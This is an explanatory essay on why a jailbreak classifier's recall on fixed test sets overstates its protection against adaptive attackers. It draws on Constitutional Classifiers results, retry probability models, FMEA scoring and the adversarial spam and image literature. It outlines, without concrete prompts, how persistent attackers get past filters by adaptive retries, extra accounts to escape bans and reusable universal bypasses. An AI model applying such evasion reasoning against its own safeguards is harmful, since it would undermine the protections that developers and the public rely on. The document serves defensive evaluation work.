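# Why classifier recall on static tests overstates protection against adaptive jailbreakers

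## What a content classifier's recall measures and how a risk analysis uses it

A content classifier is a program that scores how likely a text is to contain a forbidden kind of material. Companies that run large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, add classifiers to them because training a model to refuse dangerous requests works only part of the time. People get past the refusals with jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to give help its safeguards should withhold. Much of the published work on these classifiers concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where developers see the gravest risk from misuse.

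Recall is the share of harmful items in a test set that a classifier flags. It is the easiest number to find for estimating how much a filter lowers risk. Whether a filter with 95% recall also removes 95% of the risk depends on who writes the text it classifies.

### How a classifier guards a model

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. It has two classifiers, each a language model no larger than the main model and retrained for the task. The input classifier scores the user's prompt. The output classifier scores the answer as the main model produces it. After every token (a word or part of a word), it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off once that estimate passes a set level, called the threshold. A classifier-guarded model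 is a language model whose inputs, outputs or both pass through a separate classifier that can block them.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) later replaced the pair with an "exchange" classifier, which scores an answer together with the prompt that produced it. The paper also added a first check that uses very little compute and escalates suspicious conversations to the more compute-intensive exchange classifier. The first check cannot refuse a conversation, so a high false-alarm rate is acceptable. In a month-long trial on live traffic, it escalated about 5.5% of conversations, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal.

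Both teams aimed their filters mainly at universal jailbreaks, which are single jailbreaks that work on most harmful requests in a domain. A jailbreak that extracts only one answer is of limited use to someone who must carry out a long technical process and cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one, but a universal jailbreak would help that person at every step. Researchers use different numerical cut-offs for "most", so comparing studies' counts of universal jailbreaks means little without knowing the cut-off each study used.

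### Recall, miss rate and false-positive rate

Suppose an evaluator runs a filter over 10,000 harmful prompts and 100,000 harmless ones, and counts the results.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Harmless prompts | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

In the top row, recall is 9,500 out of 10,000, or 95%, and the miss rate is the remaining 500 out of 10,000, or 5%. The miss rate always equals one minus recall. In the bottom row, the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless items that the classifier wrongly flags, is 100 out of 100,000, or 0.1%. *TWGuard* (2026), a case study of a guardrail adapted to one linguistic setting, uses two of these standard measures, recall and the false-positive rate, along with precision, the share of flagged items that are harmful. It includes false positives because they had annoyed users and raised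 maintenance costs in deployment.

The miss rate is easy to confuse with residual risk, which *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) defines as the probability that a model generates harmful content and the guardrail then accepts it. The miss rate measures only how often the guardrail accepts harmful content, so to calculate residual risk, an analyst also has to know how often the model generates it.

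Every figure in the table except the totals changes with the threshold. A lower threshold catches more harmful prompts but also blocks more harmless ones, so a recall figure is incomplete without its false-positive rate. False positives tend to limit how low the threshold can go, because harmful conversations are rare. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, then out of a million conversations the filter in the table will catch 95 of the 100 harmful ones and wrongly flag about 1,000 others. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the thresholds of the classifiers they compared so that each refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds and kept the one with the highest recall on their jailbreak data that stayed within set limits on false positives. One limit was half a percentage point of extra refusals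 on multi-turn WildChat conversations. An earlier prototype of theirs, whose design and thresholds favoured robustness, refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic.

### Where the harmful prompts come from

The table also leaves out how the evaluator obtained the 10,000 harmful prompts. Usually they come from a fixed set collected or generated before the test. Static recall is the share of harmful prompts in such a set that a classifier flags, when nobody chose the prompts in reaction to that classifier. It can also be called benign-distribution recall, as long as "benign" refers to how the prompts were chosen and not to their content.

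An adaptive attacker sees whether the filter blocked an attempt and changes the next one accordingly, so the prompts they send depend on the filter.

The best-known published 95% figure comes from a careful but static test. Sharma and colleagues assembled jailbreak attempts against ten questions about chemical weapons, drawing on published methods, their own internal testing and text transformations. They discarded prompts that failed to draw a harmful answer even from a model without safety training. They held out 5,681 attempts built from elements they had not used to augment the classifiers' training data. The model refused over 95% of these with the classifiers and 14% without them. Some of the held-out attempts were designed to get round classifier-guarded systems, but nobody revised an attempt after seeing the classifier under test block it.

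That 95% describes the whole guarded system, since it includes the main model's own refusals. It also depends on the grading, which counted an attempt as successful only if the answer covered at least a quarter of the topics in an unrestricted model's answer and at least two distinct harmful ones. In a later summary for general readers, Anthropic reports that jailbreak success fell from 86% to 4.4% and describes this as blocking 95% of the attacks that might otherwise have passed the model's built-in safety training. This second 95% matches the reported drop, since 4.4 is about 5% of 86. It is a reasonable stand-in for the classifiers' contribution, though it is not a recall in the strict sense of the table above.

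### What the confidence interval covers

A sceptic might suspect the sample. With 500 misses in 10,000 prompts, though, sampling error is small. The usual 95% interval for a proportion *p* measured on *n* independent items is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

For *p* = 0.05 and *n* = 10,000 this gives 5% ± 0.4 percentage points, so the miss rate lies between about 4.6% and 5.4%. Sharma and colleagues drew the same kind of error bars, and the formula gives roughly ±0.5 points for their 4.4% of 5,681 attempts. Their true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger, because the formula assumes independent items, while thousands of their attempts targeted the same ten questions and many shared components. Even an interval three times as wide would leave the miss rate below 10%.

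The interval describes the miss rate only on further prompts drawn in the same way as the first 10,000. An evaluator who collected a million prompts from the same source would shrink the interval to about ±0.04 points but learn nothing more about prompts that people write after seeing what the filter blocks.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

Engineers can use a recall figure like 95% in failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a table that lists the ways a system can fail and rates each one. Fakhravar (2020), in *Application of Failure Modes and Effects Analysis in the Engineering Design Process*, traces FMEA to a United States military standard of 1949, from which it spread to the Apollo programme and, in the 1970s, to the car industry. The procedure starts from what each part of the system should do. According to Shefa and Topcu (2025), in *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety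 Analysis Methods*, the team then lists the ways each part can fail to do its job, called failure modes, works out the causes and effects of each, scores them, and proposes remedies. Shefa and Topcu also note how much the scores depend on the analyst's judgement.

The method has begun to appear in writing on AI. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) lists it among risk-management strategies for systems built on language models. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) gives an example entry in which the component is the training that aligns a model with human wishes, and the failure is that the model learns to deceive its reviewers.

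Each failure mode gets three ratings, usually from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst. Severity is how bad the failure is. Occurrence is how often its cause arises; AAPM's *FMEA Guide*, written for medical physicists, defines it as the likelihood that a particular cause of the failure exists. Detection is how likely the existing controls are to miss the problem, so a good control gets a low score. The team multiplies the three ratings to get a risk priority number from 1 to 1,000, which it uses to decide which failure modes to work on first.

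For detection, some published scales translate percentages directly into ranks. Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2016), in *FMEA Based Risk Assessment of Component Failure Modes in Industrial Radiography*, used one such scale to assess the devices that hold radioactive sources for inspecting welds:

| Detection rating | Probability of detection |
|---|---|
| 1 | 86–100% |
| 2 | 76–85% |
| 3 | 66–75% |
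| 4 | 56–65% |
| 5 | 46–55% |
| 6 | 36–45% |
| 7 | 26–35% |
| 8 | 16–25% |
| 9 | 6–15% |
| 10 | 0–5% |

Their worst row was internal damage to the tube that guides the source, which scored 3 for occurrence, 8 for severity and 9 for detection, for a product of 216. Detection scored 9 because operators had no way to find the damage. The team judged that severity depended mainly on human actions, and that the practical way to bring down the worst numbers was to improve detection. A developer who cannot make weapons instructions less dangerous and adds a filter to catch them follows the same logic.

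Radiotherapy offers a precedent for turning the strength of a check into a detection score. *A risk assessment of automated treatment planning and recommendations for clinical deployment* grades each quality check as very, moderately or somewhat effective, assumes that it leaves 20%, 50% or 80% of failures undetected, and converts the reduced percentage back into a rating. It therefore assumes that a very effective check stops 80% of failures. An analyst who applied this method to a filter and used static recall as the measure of effectiveness would assume that the filter stops 95%.

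### The running example

One example is the failure mode "the guarded model gives weapons-relevant instructions" for a model whose filter has 95% static recall. The severity and occurrence ratings are illustrative assumptions on Pandey and colleagues' scales.

| Failure mode | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The guarded model gives weapons-relevant instructions | 9 | 3 | 1 | 27 |

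A severity of 9 means a hazardous failure that may kill a worker or cause major injury to the public. The scale was designed for radiography, and a weapon could do far more harm, but a severity of 10 would raise the product only to 30. An occurrence of 3 here means that in one conversation in 10,000, a user asks for such instructions in a form that the main model would answer without the classifier. The detection rating is 1 because 95% falls in the scale's band from 86% to 100%. *A Case Study on Improving Intensive Care Unit (ICU) Services Reliability* puts the boundary for rank 1 at 90%, which would give the same rating.

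Pandey and colleagues treated a risk priority number of 100 or less as acceptable, but there is no agreed limit. They cite other work that accepts anything under 200, and *A technology‐specific risk analysis of surface guided radiation therapy* selects rows at 100 or more for further study, partly to keep the number of rows manageable. A score of 27 is below all three thresholds. Without the filter, the detection rating would be 10 and the product 270, a level at which Pandey and colleagues recommend corrective action. The whole improvement comes from the filter's recall, and even at 66% recall the row would score 81, still below all three thresholds.

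A recall percentage is harder to place on a detection scale defined in words. Fakhravar bases the detection rating on the type of control and rates a pass/fail or reliability test 2 to 4. If an analyst counted a fixed benchmark as such a test, the row would score between 54 and 108, a range that includes the threshold of 100. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* reserves rank 6 for detection that is "indirect, delayed, or easily circumvented", but an analyst can't determine from a recall figure whether a filter is easy to circumvent.

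On the percentage scale, the row implies that dangerous instructions reach a user in one conversation in 200,000, because one conversation in 10,000 includes a dangerous request and the filter misses 5% of those. That holds if dangerous requests arrive one at a time and resemble the prompts in the test set. A similar assumption may hold for a guide tube, which wears in the same way whether or not an inspector can find the damage. But a user who is blocked can rewrite the prompt and try again until they give up or the operator stops them, and may get through far more often than the miss rate suggests.

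## How a low miss rate can go with a high success rate for attackers

Static recall is an average over a fixed collection of prompts. Call the collection *D*, and let *m*(*x*) be 1 if the filter misses prompt *x* and 0 if it flags it. Then

static recall = 1 − the average of *m*(*x*) over the prompts in *D*.

An attacker's chance of success has a different form. An adaptive attacker with a budget of *n* attempts writes up to *n* prompts, *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, and stops when one works. Let *u*(*x*) be 1 if the answer to *x* gives the attacker useful harmful help, and 0 otherwise. Then

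success within *n* attempts = the probability that at least one of *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ has both *m*(*x*) = 1 and *u*(*x*) = 1.

This probability depends on how the attacker searches and for how long, not on *D*. A filter could miss only one prompt in a million, but an attacker who knew that prompt would succeed every time. A filter could also miss half of all harmful prompts without helping attackers, if the model gave no usable answer to any of the missed prompts.

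A simple formula connects the two quantities under strong assumptions. Suppose every attempt has the same chance *p* of getting a useful answer past the filter, and the outcome of one attempt has no bearing on the next. All *n* attempts then fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so

success within *n* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If every miss is useful and the attempts resemble the test set, *p* equals the miss rate, and the formula gives these figures:

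| Static recall | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 20 attempts | 100 attempts | Attempts needed for even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 40% | 64% | 99.4% | 14 |
| 99% | 1% | 10% | 18% | 63% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 1% | 2% | 10% | 693 |

At 95% recall, the filter blocks 19 attempts in 20, but an attacker who makes 100 attempts almost always succeeds. Cutting the miss rate from 5% to 1% means the attacker needs about five times as many attempts. Whether that is enough protection depends on how many attempts the attacker can make.

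### Origins in spam filtering and image recognition

An early formal version of this problem concerned spam. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) observed that almost all data-mining methods assumed the process producing the data was unaffected by the classifier. Some methods allowed the data to drift over time, but not in response to the classifier. The paper treats spam filtering as a game in which the spammer gains when a message gets through and loses something with each change made to it. The spammer stops when further changes would lose more than they gain, since a message altered beyond recognition no longer sells anything.

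The experiments used 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages. A standard filter missed 94 of the unaltered spam messages, a recall of about 80%. When the simulated spammer could make up to 20 small changes to each message, the same filter missed all 481, a recall of zero. It still wrongly flagged only two legitimate messages. Dalvi and colleagues then rebuilt the filter to account for the spammer's changes, and it missed 93. In a version of the simulation that allowed fewer kinds of change, the spammer got 408 messages through the standard filter and 164 through the rebuilt one. Both the drop in recall and the recovery would probably be smaller in practice, because the simulation let each side know everything about the other.

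Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, dropped the assumption that the attacker knows the filter. Their attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it lets through, and learns more only by sending further messages. A cost function *a*(*x*) measures how far a message *x* departs from the one the spammer would ideally send. The attacker looks for a message that achieves

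minimal adversarial cost = the minimum of *a*(*x*) over all messages *x* that the filter lets through.

Recall averages a filter's performance over many messages, but an adaptive attacker needs only the message the filter handles worst, so a filter can have high recall and still be easy to get past. Lowd and Meek point out that their version of the attacker's problem assumes no distribution of messages.

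Lowd and Meek trained two filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labelled by hand, and ran their search 1,000 times for each combination of filter and word list. The median search took between 9,000 and 261,000 queries, depending on the combination. More than half the time, the number of changes in the disguised message was within 17% of the true minimum. In 16% of runs against one filter and 28% against the other, the search could not start because the attacker failed to find a single change that altered the filter's verdict. Lowd and Meek thought that a real spammer could probably get round this by starting from a different pair of messages. The query counts also overstate the difficulty somewhat, because they designed the search to be easy to analyse and did not try to make it fast.

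Image recognition showed a larger gap between error on test images and error under search. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues trained networks to read handwritten digits, and three of these misread only 1.5% to 1.9% of test images. The researchers then searched for small changes that would make each network misread images it had read correctly, and accuracy on the altered images fell to 0%. With random noise strong enough to leave the digits hardly readable, accuracy was still 51%. Szegedy and colleagues describe the failures as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image rarely finds.

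*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) shows how far apart the two measures can be with a classifier of real numbers that is wrong on every rational number (a number that can be written as a fraction) and right on all others. A number picked at random is almost certain to be irrational, so a random test of any size will almost certainly find no errors. Yet every number in the test has rational numbers arbitrarily close to it, and the classifier is wrong on all of them.

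*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) draws the distinction that matters most for content filters, between attack procedures that depend on the defender's model and those that don't. A procedure that doesn't depend on the model produces inputs from a fixed distribution, which the defender can sample and train on, but a procedure that does depend on it has no fixed distribution to sample. Gilmer and colleagues relate this to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being useful once people optimise against it. A static test set of jailbreaks, however varied, is a sample from a fixed distribution.

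These results carry over to language models only by analogy. Szegedy and colleagues could compute directly how each change to an image affected the network's error, whereas someone attacking a chatbot usually sees only its replies. The conclusion that a filter with a low miss rate can still face a high rate of successful attack depends on four premises about the attacker's situation. Some of the filter's misses must yield useful help, the attacker must be able to recognise it, and retrying must be easy. The fourth premise, that a successful bypass can be reused, isn't needed for a first success, but it largely determines how much harm follows.

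### Some misses yield useful help

A filter's misses would do little harm if getting past the filter also spoiled the answer, and there is good evidence that this happens. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) measured the effect on models that researchers had trained to refuse harmless questions with checkable answers, in subjects such as biology and mathematics. Attacks that got past the refusals also made the answers less useful, a loss the paper calls the jailbreak tax.

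Cunningham and colleagues found a large loss of accuracy in a stronger model, Claude Opus 4. They applied two attacks of the kinds that had beaten an earlier classifier system while the model answered GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under the first attack and to 49% under the second. Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The first attack therefore left the model with about 15% of its margin over guessing, and the second left it with about half.

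The objection is strong against the first of those attacks but much weaker against the second, and an attacker can choose either. Cunningham and colleagues draw the same conclusion from the variation among attacks, and expect that attackers can develop new bypasses that preserve more of the model's ability.

More recent evidence suggests that jailbroken models lose less accuracy as models improve. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, ran 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models and five science benchmarks, and tried ten ways of asking each question to avoid understating what an attacker could get. The average loss was 33.1% of normal accuracy for Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, and 7.7% for Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning effort. One attack got past the deployed classifier on 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology prompts and reduced accuracy by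 less than 5%, while most of the others almost never got past it. The classifier would look strong if its results were averaged over all the attacks, even though an attacker needs only the best one.

Zhu and colleagues recommend that safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to deploy, should not count on a meaningful loss of ability. Their evidence comes from one company's models and from multiple-choice questions that stand in for harmful tasks. Some of their results also give the objection some support. The loss was greater on questions that required reasoning than on those that mainly tested recall, and in a preliminary test on a task that required several actions, the average loss was 40% even for a version of Opus 4.6. Degraded answers may still hinder someone who wants the model to do a long piece of work unaided, but they are a poor reason to assume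 that *u*(*x*) is zero for everything the filter misses.

### The attacker can recognise success

After each attempt, an attacker can usually tell whether the filter stepped in, because a blocked answer never arrives or breaks off partway. Judging whether an answer is any good is harder, and a novice may be unable to do it. Sharma and colleagues note that participants in their bug bounty, which paid outsiders for finding jailbreaks, had more help than a real user would. For most of the programme, participants learned which of their answers had met the grading standard and could then submit once more.

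This objection changes the calculation. Suppose that 5% of attempts get past the filter, and that half of the answers that get past are correct. An expert who can spot wrong answers can keep trying until a correct one gets through, so the chance of obtaining one within *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − 0.025)ⁿ. That is 22% after 10 attempts and 92% after 100. A novice who stops at the first answer that gets through has a 20% chance of obtaining a correct one after 10 attempts and just under 50% after 100. The novice's chance can never exceed 50%, because half of the answers that get through are wrong.

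A novice is therefore limited by how reliable the bypass is, and more attempts cannot make it more reliable. This is partly why Sharma and colleagues concentrate on universal jailbreaks. However, a novice may receive a bypass from an expert who has already checked that it works. The objection is most reassuring when a novice works alone with a bypass that garbles many of the answers.

### Retrying is cheap

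Rewriting a blocked prompt takes little effort, and the retry formula treats it as free. The operator can make it costly by keeping logs and closing accounts. Suppose that each blocked attempt leads to a ban with probability *b* before the attacker can try again. Keeping the other assumptions of the retry formula, the chance of a success before the ban is

*p* / (*p* + *b* − *pb*).

For a miss rate of 5%, this gives:

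| Share of blocked attempts that lead to a ban | Chance of success before the ban |
|---|---|
| 5% | 51% |
| 20% | 21% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 100% | 5% |

The attacker's chance of success equals the miss rate only in the last row, where the operator bans every user at the first block. That policy would also ban honest users. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, an honest user who sends 1,000 harmless prompts has about a 63% chance of triggering at least one block, if the false alarms are independent. An attacker can also open more accounts. If one block in five leads to a ban and the operator cannot link the accounts, using five accounts raises the attacker's chance of success from 21% to 69%.

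Monitoring works much better against a long search. Even if only one blocked attempt in 1,000 led to a ban, an account would have about a 0.01% chance of surviving 9,000 blocked attempts, which is roughly the number of queries in the easiest of Lowd and Meek's median cases. This is a strong argument against the claim that persistent attackers always succeed. But the protection comes from the operator's ability to notice attackers and keep them out, which static recall doesn't measure. An analyst who wants to count this protection needs separate evidence on how quickly the operator acts and how easily a banned user returns.

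### A success can be reused

A bypass is more useful to an attacker if it also works on other questions, for other people or against other models. Adversarial examples in image recognition often worked against other models. Szegedy and colleagues altered images to fool one digit-reading network, then tested them on networks with different designs. The error rates ranged from 2% to 87%, depending on the pair of networks. Many of the images also fooled networks trained on entirely different examples. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) considered this transfer the most intriguing fact about such inputs and attributed it to the networks' largely linear response to their inputs.

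That range is wide, which is a reason for caution. Jailbreak results also show that success on one question does not guarantee success on another. In Sharma and colleagues' bug bounty, more than 30 reports succeeded on the easiest of the ten questions and only four on the hardest.

Developers can also retrain a filter once they learn of a bypass. Lowd and Meek asked whether knowing how to beat a filter today would still help tomorrow, but left the question open. The results of Dalvi and colleagues' simulation are partly encouraging. Their rebuilt filter missed about as few altered messages as the original had missed unaltered ones. But when the two sides kept responding to each other, the filter's performance in one version of the game kept alternating between two levels.

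Reuse matters even if the developer eventually closes the bypass. If a search takes 1,000 attempts and the bypass then works 100 times before the developer closes it, the attacker has made about 11 attempts per success, counting the 100 uses. An analyst who treats each of those uses as an independent attempt with a 5% chance of success will understate the harm by a factor of 20 for as long as the bypass lasts.

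### When attempts are not independent

The retry formula assumes that attempts are independent, and few real attempts are. Two filters can both have 95% recall on a static test set that samples evenly from many techniques, but miss attacks in different ways. A "leaky" filter misses each technique 5% of the time, at random. A "patchy" filter always misses 5% of techniques and always catches the rest.

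| | Leaky filter | Patchy filter |
|---|---|---|
| Static recall | 95% | 95% |
| Success within 100 attempts, always with the same technique | 99.4% | 5% |
| Success within 100 attempts, with a new technique each time | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| Chance that a technique works again after one success | 5% | 100% |
| Average attempts needed to get answers to ten questions | 200 | 29 |

The last row assumes that the attacker changes technique after every failure and keeps any technique that works. Against either filter, the attacker needs 20 attempts on average to get a first answer. Each of the remaining nine questions then takes another 20 attempts on average against the leaky filter, but only one against the patchy filter.

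Static recall doesn't distinguish these filters, and neither is better against every attacker. The patchy filter stops 95% of people who know one technique and keep repeating it, so the retry formula greatly overstates their chance of success. Someone who can vary the technique gets a first answer through the patchy filter at least as quickly as through the leaky one, and after that the patchy filter blocks almost none of their attempts. An evaluator can begin to distinguish the two by testing each technique many times and reporting a separate miss rate for each.

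Real filters probably fall between these extremes. A classifier will usually give the same prompt the same score, so repeating a prompt word for word gains an attacker little at the input stage, although the main model's answer may vary between runs. The classifier is also likely to treat small rewordings similarly. Both effects make retries less productive than the formula implies.

Learning works in the opposite direction. If the chance of success on attempt *t* is *p*ₜ, given that all earlier attempts have failed, the formula becomes

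success within *n* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ).

Suppose a filter has 99% static recall, and an attacker's chance of success starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point with each failure. This rate of learning is invented to show how much learning can affect the result. The attacker has a 43% chance of success within 10 attempts and a 90% chance within 20. If the chance stayed at 1% per attempt, those figures would be 10% and 18%. The static test measures something like *p*₁, the chance of success on the first attempt, but not how fast that chance rises on later attempts.

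A similar gap between the average and the extreme appears even among users who are not adapting. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely each query is to draw out an unwanted behaviour, and uses these probabilities to forecast how the risk grows with deployment scale. It suggests monitoring the highest probability as a sign of how close a model is to the behaviour. The forecasts rely partly on future queries resembling past ones, which is a reasonable assumption for ordinary traffic but a poor one for people trying to get round a filter. The paper mentions deliberately searching for the rare behaviour during evaluation as another approach.

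### The recall an attacker leaves behind

Recall on real attack attempts can mislead in a different way, even though an adaptive person wrote the prompts. Suppose an attacker fails 999 times, succeeds on the next attempt, and then stops. The filter blocked 999 of the 1,000 harmful prompts in the operator's log, so the recorded recall is 99.9%, but the success rate counted per attacker is 100%.

The same holds for a group. If 100 attackers each fail 999 times and then succeed, the log shows 100,000 attempts and a recall of 99.9%, and every one of the attackers has got through. In general, when attackers persist until they succeed once and then stop, the recorded recall is

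1 − 1/(average number of attempts per attacker).

This figure shows that the attackers needed about 1,000 attempts each to get through. That is a meaningful obstacle if an attempt takes an hour or risks a ban, but a trivial one if a program can make a thousand attempts in an afternoon. The figure does not mean that the filter stops 99.9% of attackers, since these attackers all succeeded eventually.

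The recorded figure also depends on what attackers do next. If the first attacker uses the successful bypass for nine more questions and it works each time, the log contains 999 blocks in 1,009 attempts, a recall of 99.0%. The recorded miss rate has risen tenfold, although the filter is just as easy to break as before. If the attacker instead gives up after 999 failures, recorded recall is 100%, barely above the 99.9% recorded when the next attempt succeeds. Analysts who work from logs therefore need to count attackers as well as attempts, and to note which attackers eventually succeeded.

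### Tasks that need many answers

So far, success has meant one useful answer. Making a weapon would take many steps, and a filter that stops some answers might keep the attacker from finishing. If a task has ten steps and the attacker has an independent 60% chance of getting help with each, the chance of getting help with all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. But if a single bypass has a 60% chance of working for all ten steps and otherwise works for none, the chance of getting help with all ten is 60%. The chance for any one step is 60% in both cases, so a test that scores steps separately would give the same expected result for both.

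Sharma and colleagues use a version of the independent case, in an appendix to their paper, to translate the results of their bug bounty into real-world risk. Their model has three parts:

- The person must complete every step, and the steps are independent.
- A step succeeds 95% of the time with an answer as detailed as an unrestricted model would give, 50% of the time with half that detail, and 5% of the time otherwise.
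- With the filter in place, the person gets a detailed answer 60% of the time and a partial one 40% of the time.

The 60% comes from the most successful participant, who obtained fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions across all submissions. Each step therefore succeeds with probability 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77 with the filter, against 0.95 without it. Over 50 steps, the chance of completing the task is 7.7% (0.95⁵⁰) without the filter and about one in 470,000 (0.77⁵⁰) with it. Sharma and colleagues report a reduction of five orders of magnitude, or 100,000-fold. Their stated inputs give a smaller but still very large reduction of about 36,000-fold.

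Almost all of the reduction comes from assuming that the level of detail in the answers is independent from step to step. Suppose instead that the 60% and 40% apply to the whole task, so a person has a 60% chance of a bypass that gives detailed answers throughout and a 40% chance of one that gives partial answers throughout. The chance of completing the task is then 0.6 × 0.95ᴺ + 0.4 × 0.5ᴺ, where *N* is the number of steps.

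| Steps | Without the filter | With the filter, independent steps | With the filter, one bypass for the whole task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 7.3% | 36% |
| 50 | 7.7% | 0.0002% | 4.6% |

With a shared bypass, the filter cuts the chance of completing a 50-step task by a factor of about 1.7, compared with 36,000 if the steps are treated as independent. Both calculations use the same probabilities for each step.

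Dependence between steps can also favour the defender. If the same six steps in ten always get detailed answers and the other four always get partial ones, the chance of completing a ten-step task is 0.95⁶ × 0.5⁴, or 4.6%, compared with 7.3% under independence. The bug bounty partly fit this pattern, since some questions were much harder to get answered than others and no submission succeeded on all ten. A task whose essential steps are among the hard questions would be better protected than you would expect from the average.

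Sharma and colleagues call the model illustrative. They argue that 60% probably overstates what attackers can do, because it reflects the best of more than a hundred participants, who had feedback on their answers and an imperfect grading system to exploit. They also acknowledge that real steps depend on one another and that people can recover from some mistakes by asking again. In the ten-step example, a person who can recognise a failure and has three independent tries at each step gets help with any given step 94% of the time and with all ten 52% of the time, compared with 0.6% for one try per step.

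Using the best participant is sensible for an adaptive threat, since one capable attacker can pass a method on to others. The assumption that steps are independent is harder to defend here, because the paper's main concern is the universal jailbreak, which the multi-step model leaves out.

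## Tests on familiar, unfamiliar and replayed attacks

A recall figure depends on how the test attacks relate to the filter. Four kinds of test data are in use:

| Attacks | Relation to the filter under test | What a poor result reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Same kinds of attack as in the filter's training data | The filter has not mastered its own training material |
| Unfamiliar | Kinds that the developers kept out of training | The filter recognises the form of known attacks better than the harmful request inside them |
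| Replayed | Recorded while people attacked an older filter | Weaknesses found in the older filter are still open |
| Targeted | Developed against this filter by someone who sees what it blocks | A search can find prompts that this filter misses |

A prompt can move between categories. One that a bug-bounty participant writes to get past a prototype is a targeted attack on that prototype and a replayed attack on its successor. It becomes a familiar attack once the developers train a filter on it.

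Only targeted attacks are adaptive. The prompts in familiar, unfamiliar and replayed tests would be the same even if the filter had entirely different weaknesses, so all three measure static recall. Comparing familiar with unfamiliar attacks shows how much recall falls when attacks change for reasons unrelated to the filter. Replayed attacks test the filter against prompts that people devised to beat a similar one. Neither can show how much further recall falls when someone looks for this filter's own weaknesses.

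### The automated test of Constitutional Classifiers

Sharma and colleagues got their 95% figure from 5,681 unfamiliar attacks that they had held out. They built each attack by combining smaller elements, because combinations are more likely to succeed. They gave each altered prompt and its plain question to a model without safety training, and dropped the prompt if the two answers had too little in common.

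This filtering helps explain why as many as 86% of the attempts succeeded without the classifiers. With the classifiers, 4.4% still succeeded, or about 250 attempts. No single alteration got answers to all ten questions, so the set contained no universal jailbreak in the strictest sense.

The researchers chose the held-out attacks to differ from the input classifier's training data, but the output classifier sees only the model's answers, which may not look new. The output classifier did better on the held-out attacks than on familiar ones. Sharma and colleagues suggest this was also because the held-out attacks degraded the model's answers more often, which made them look suspicious. An attacker who found a way to get clean answers would remove that advantage.

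The automated test also scored complete answers, whereas a real user sees the text as it appears. In a separate check on 10,000 answers, the system blocked 96.7%, but in 1.17% of attempts the output classifier stopped the answer only after the visible part had become harmful. Counting those as misses lowers the figure to about 95.5%, a small correction that a static test is well suited to finding.

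### Whether the thresholds were tuned on the test data

Sharma and colleagues chose their thresholds on jailbreak data that included the 5,681 held-out attempts, and they mention no separate portion for tuning. They may therefore have set the thresholds on the same prompts they used to calculate the headline figure.

Any resulting bias from chance is probably small, because there were only two thresholds to choose and the false-positive limits narrowed the choice further. With 5,681 attempts, the 4.4% figure has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points, and picking the best of many similar settings is unlikely to improve the result by more than a few times that.

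More seriously, the thresholds may suit this particular mixture of attacks. If many of the held-out attempts produce garbled answers that the output classifier catches easily, thresholds tuned on this set may rely too heavily on that classifier. Tuning on some kinds of attack and reporting results on others would have removed this doubt with little extra work, although the test would still have been static.

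### Replayed attacks favour the new filter

Sharma and colleagues also replayed a random 10% of the prompts from their bug bounty against several versions of the system. They counted an attempt as successful if the answer had at least half the detail of an unrestricted model's answer.

| System | Share of replayed prompts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Model without safety training | about 16% |
| Model with ordinary safety training | about 14% |
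| With the input classifier added | 2% |
| With both classifiers | 0.5% |

Most of these prompts failed even on the unrestricted model. The researchers think this is because participants changed the meaning of the questions while trying to get past the filter. A log of real attempts therefore contains many prompts that would be useless to an attacker, unlike the automated test set, where every prompt had passed a check.

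An improved version of the classifiers did even better on the replayed prompts, and its false-positive rate on Claude.ai traffic was about 1.74%, far below the prototype's. But Sharma and colleagues warn that the replay result may not be fully representative, because the participants had not targeted the improved system.

The warning deserves more prominence than it has in the paper, because replaying recorded attacks favours the newer filter. The patchy filter described earlier always misses the same 5% of techniques. An attacker who wants ten answers needs 29 attempts on average, and the filter blocks 19 of them, or about 66%. If the developer replaces it with a filter that misses a new random 5% of techniques, the new filter will block about 95% of the recorded attempts. It will look far stronger, but a new attacker will still need 29 attempts on average to get ten answers, and the filter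 will block about 66% of them.

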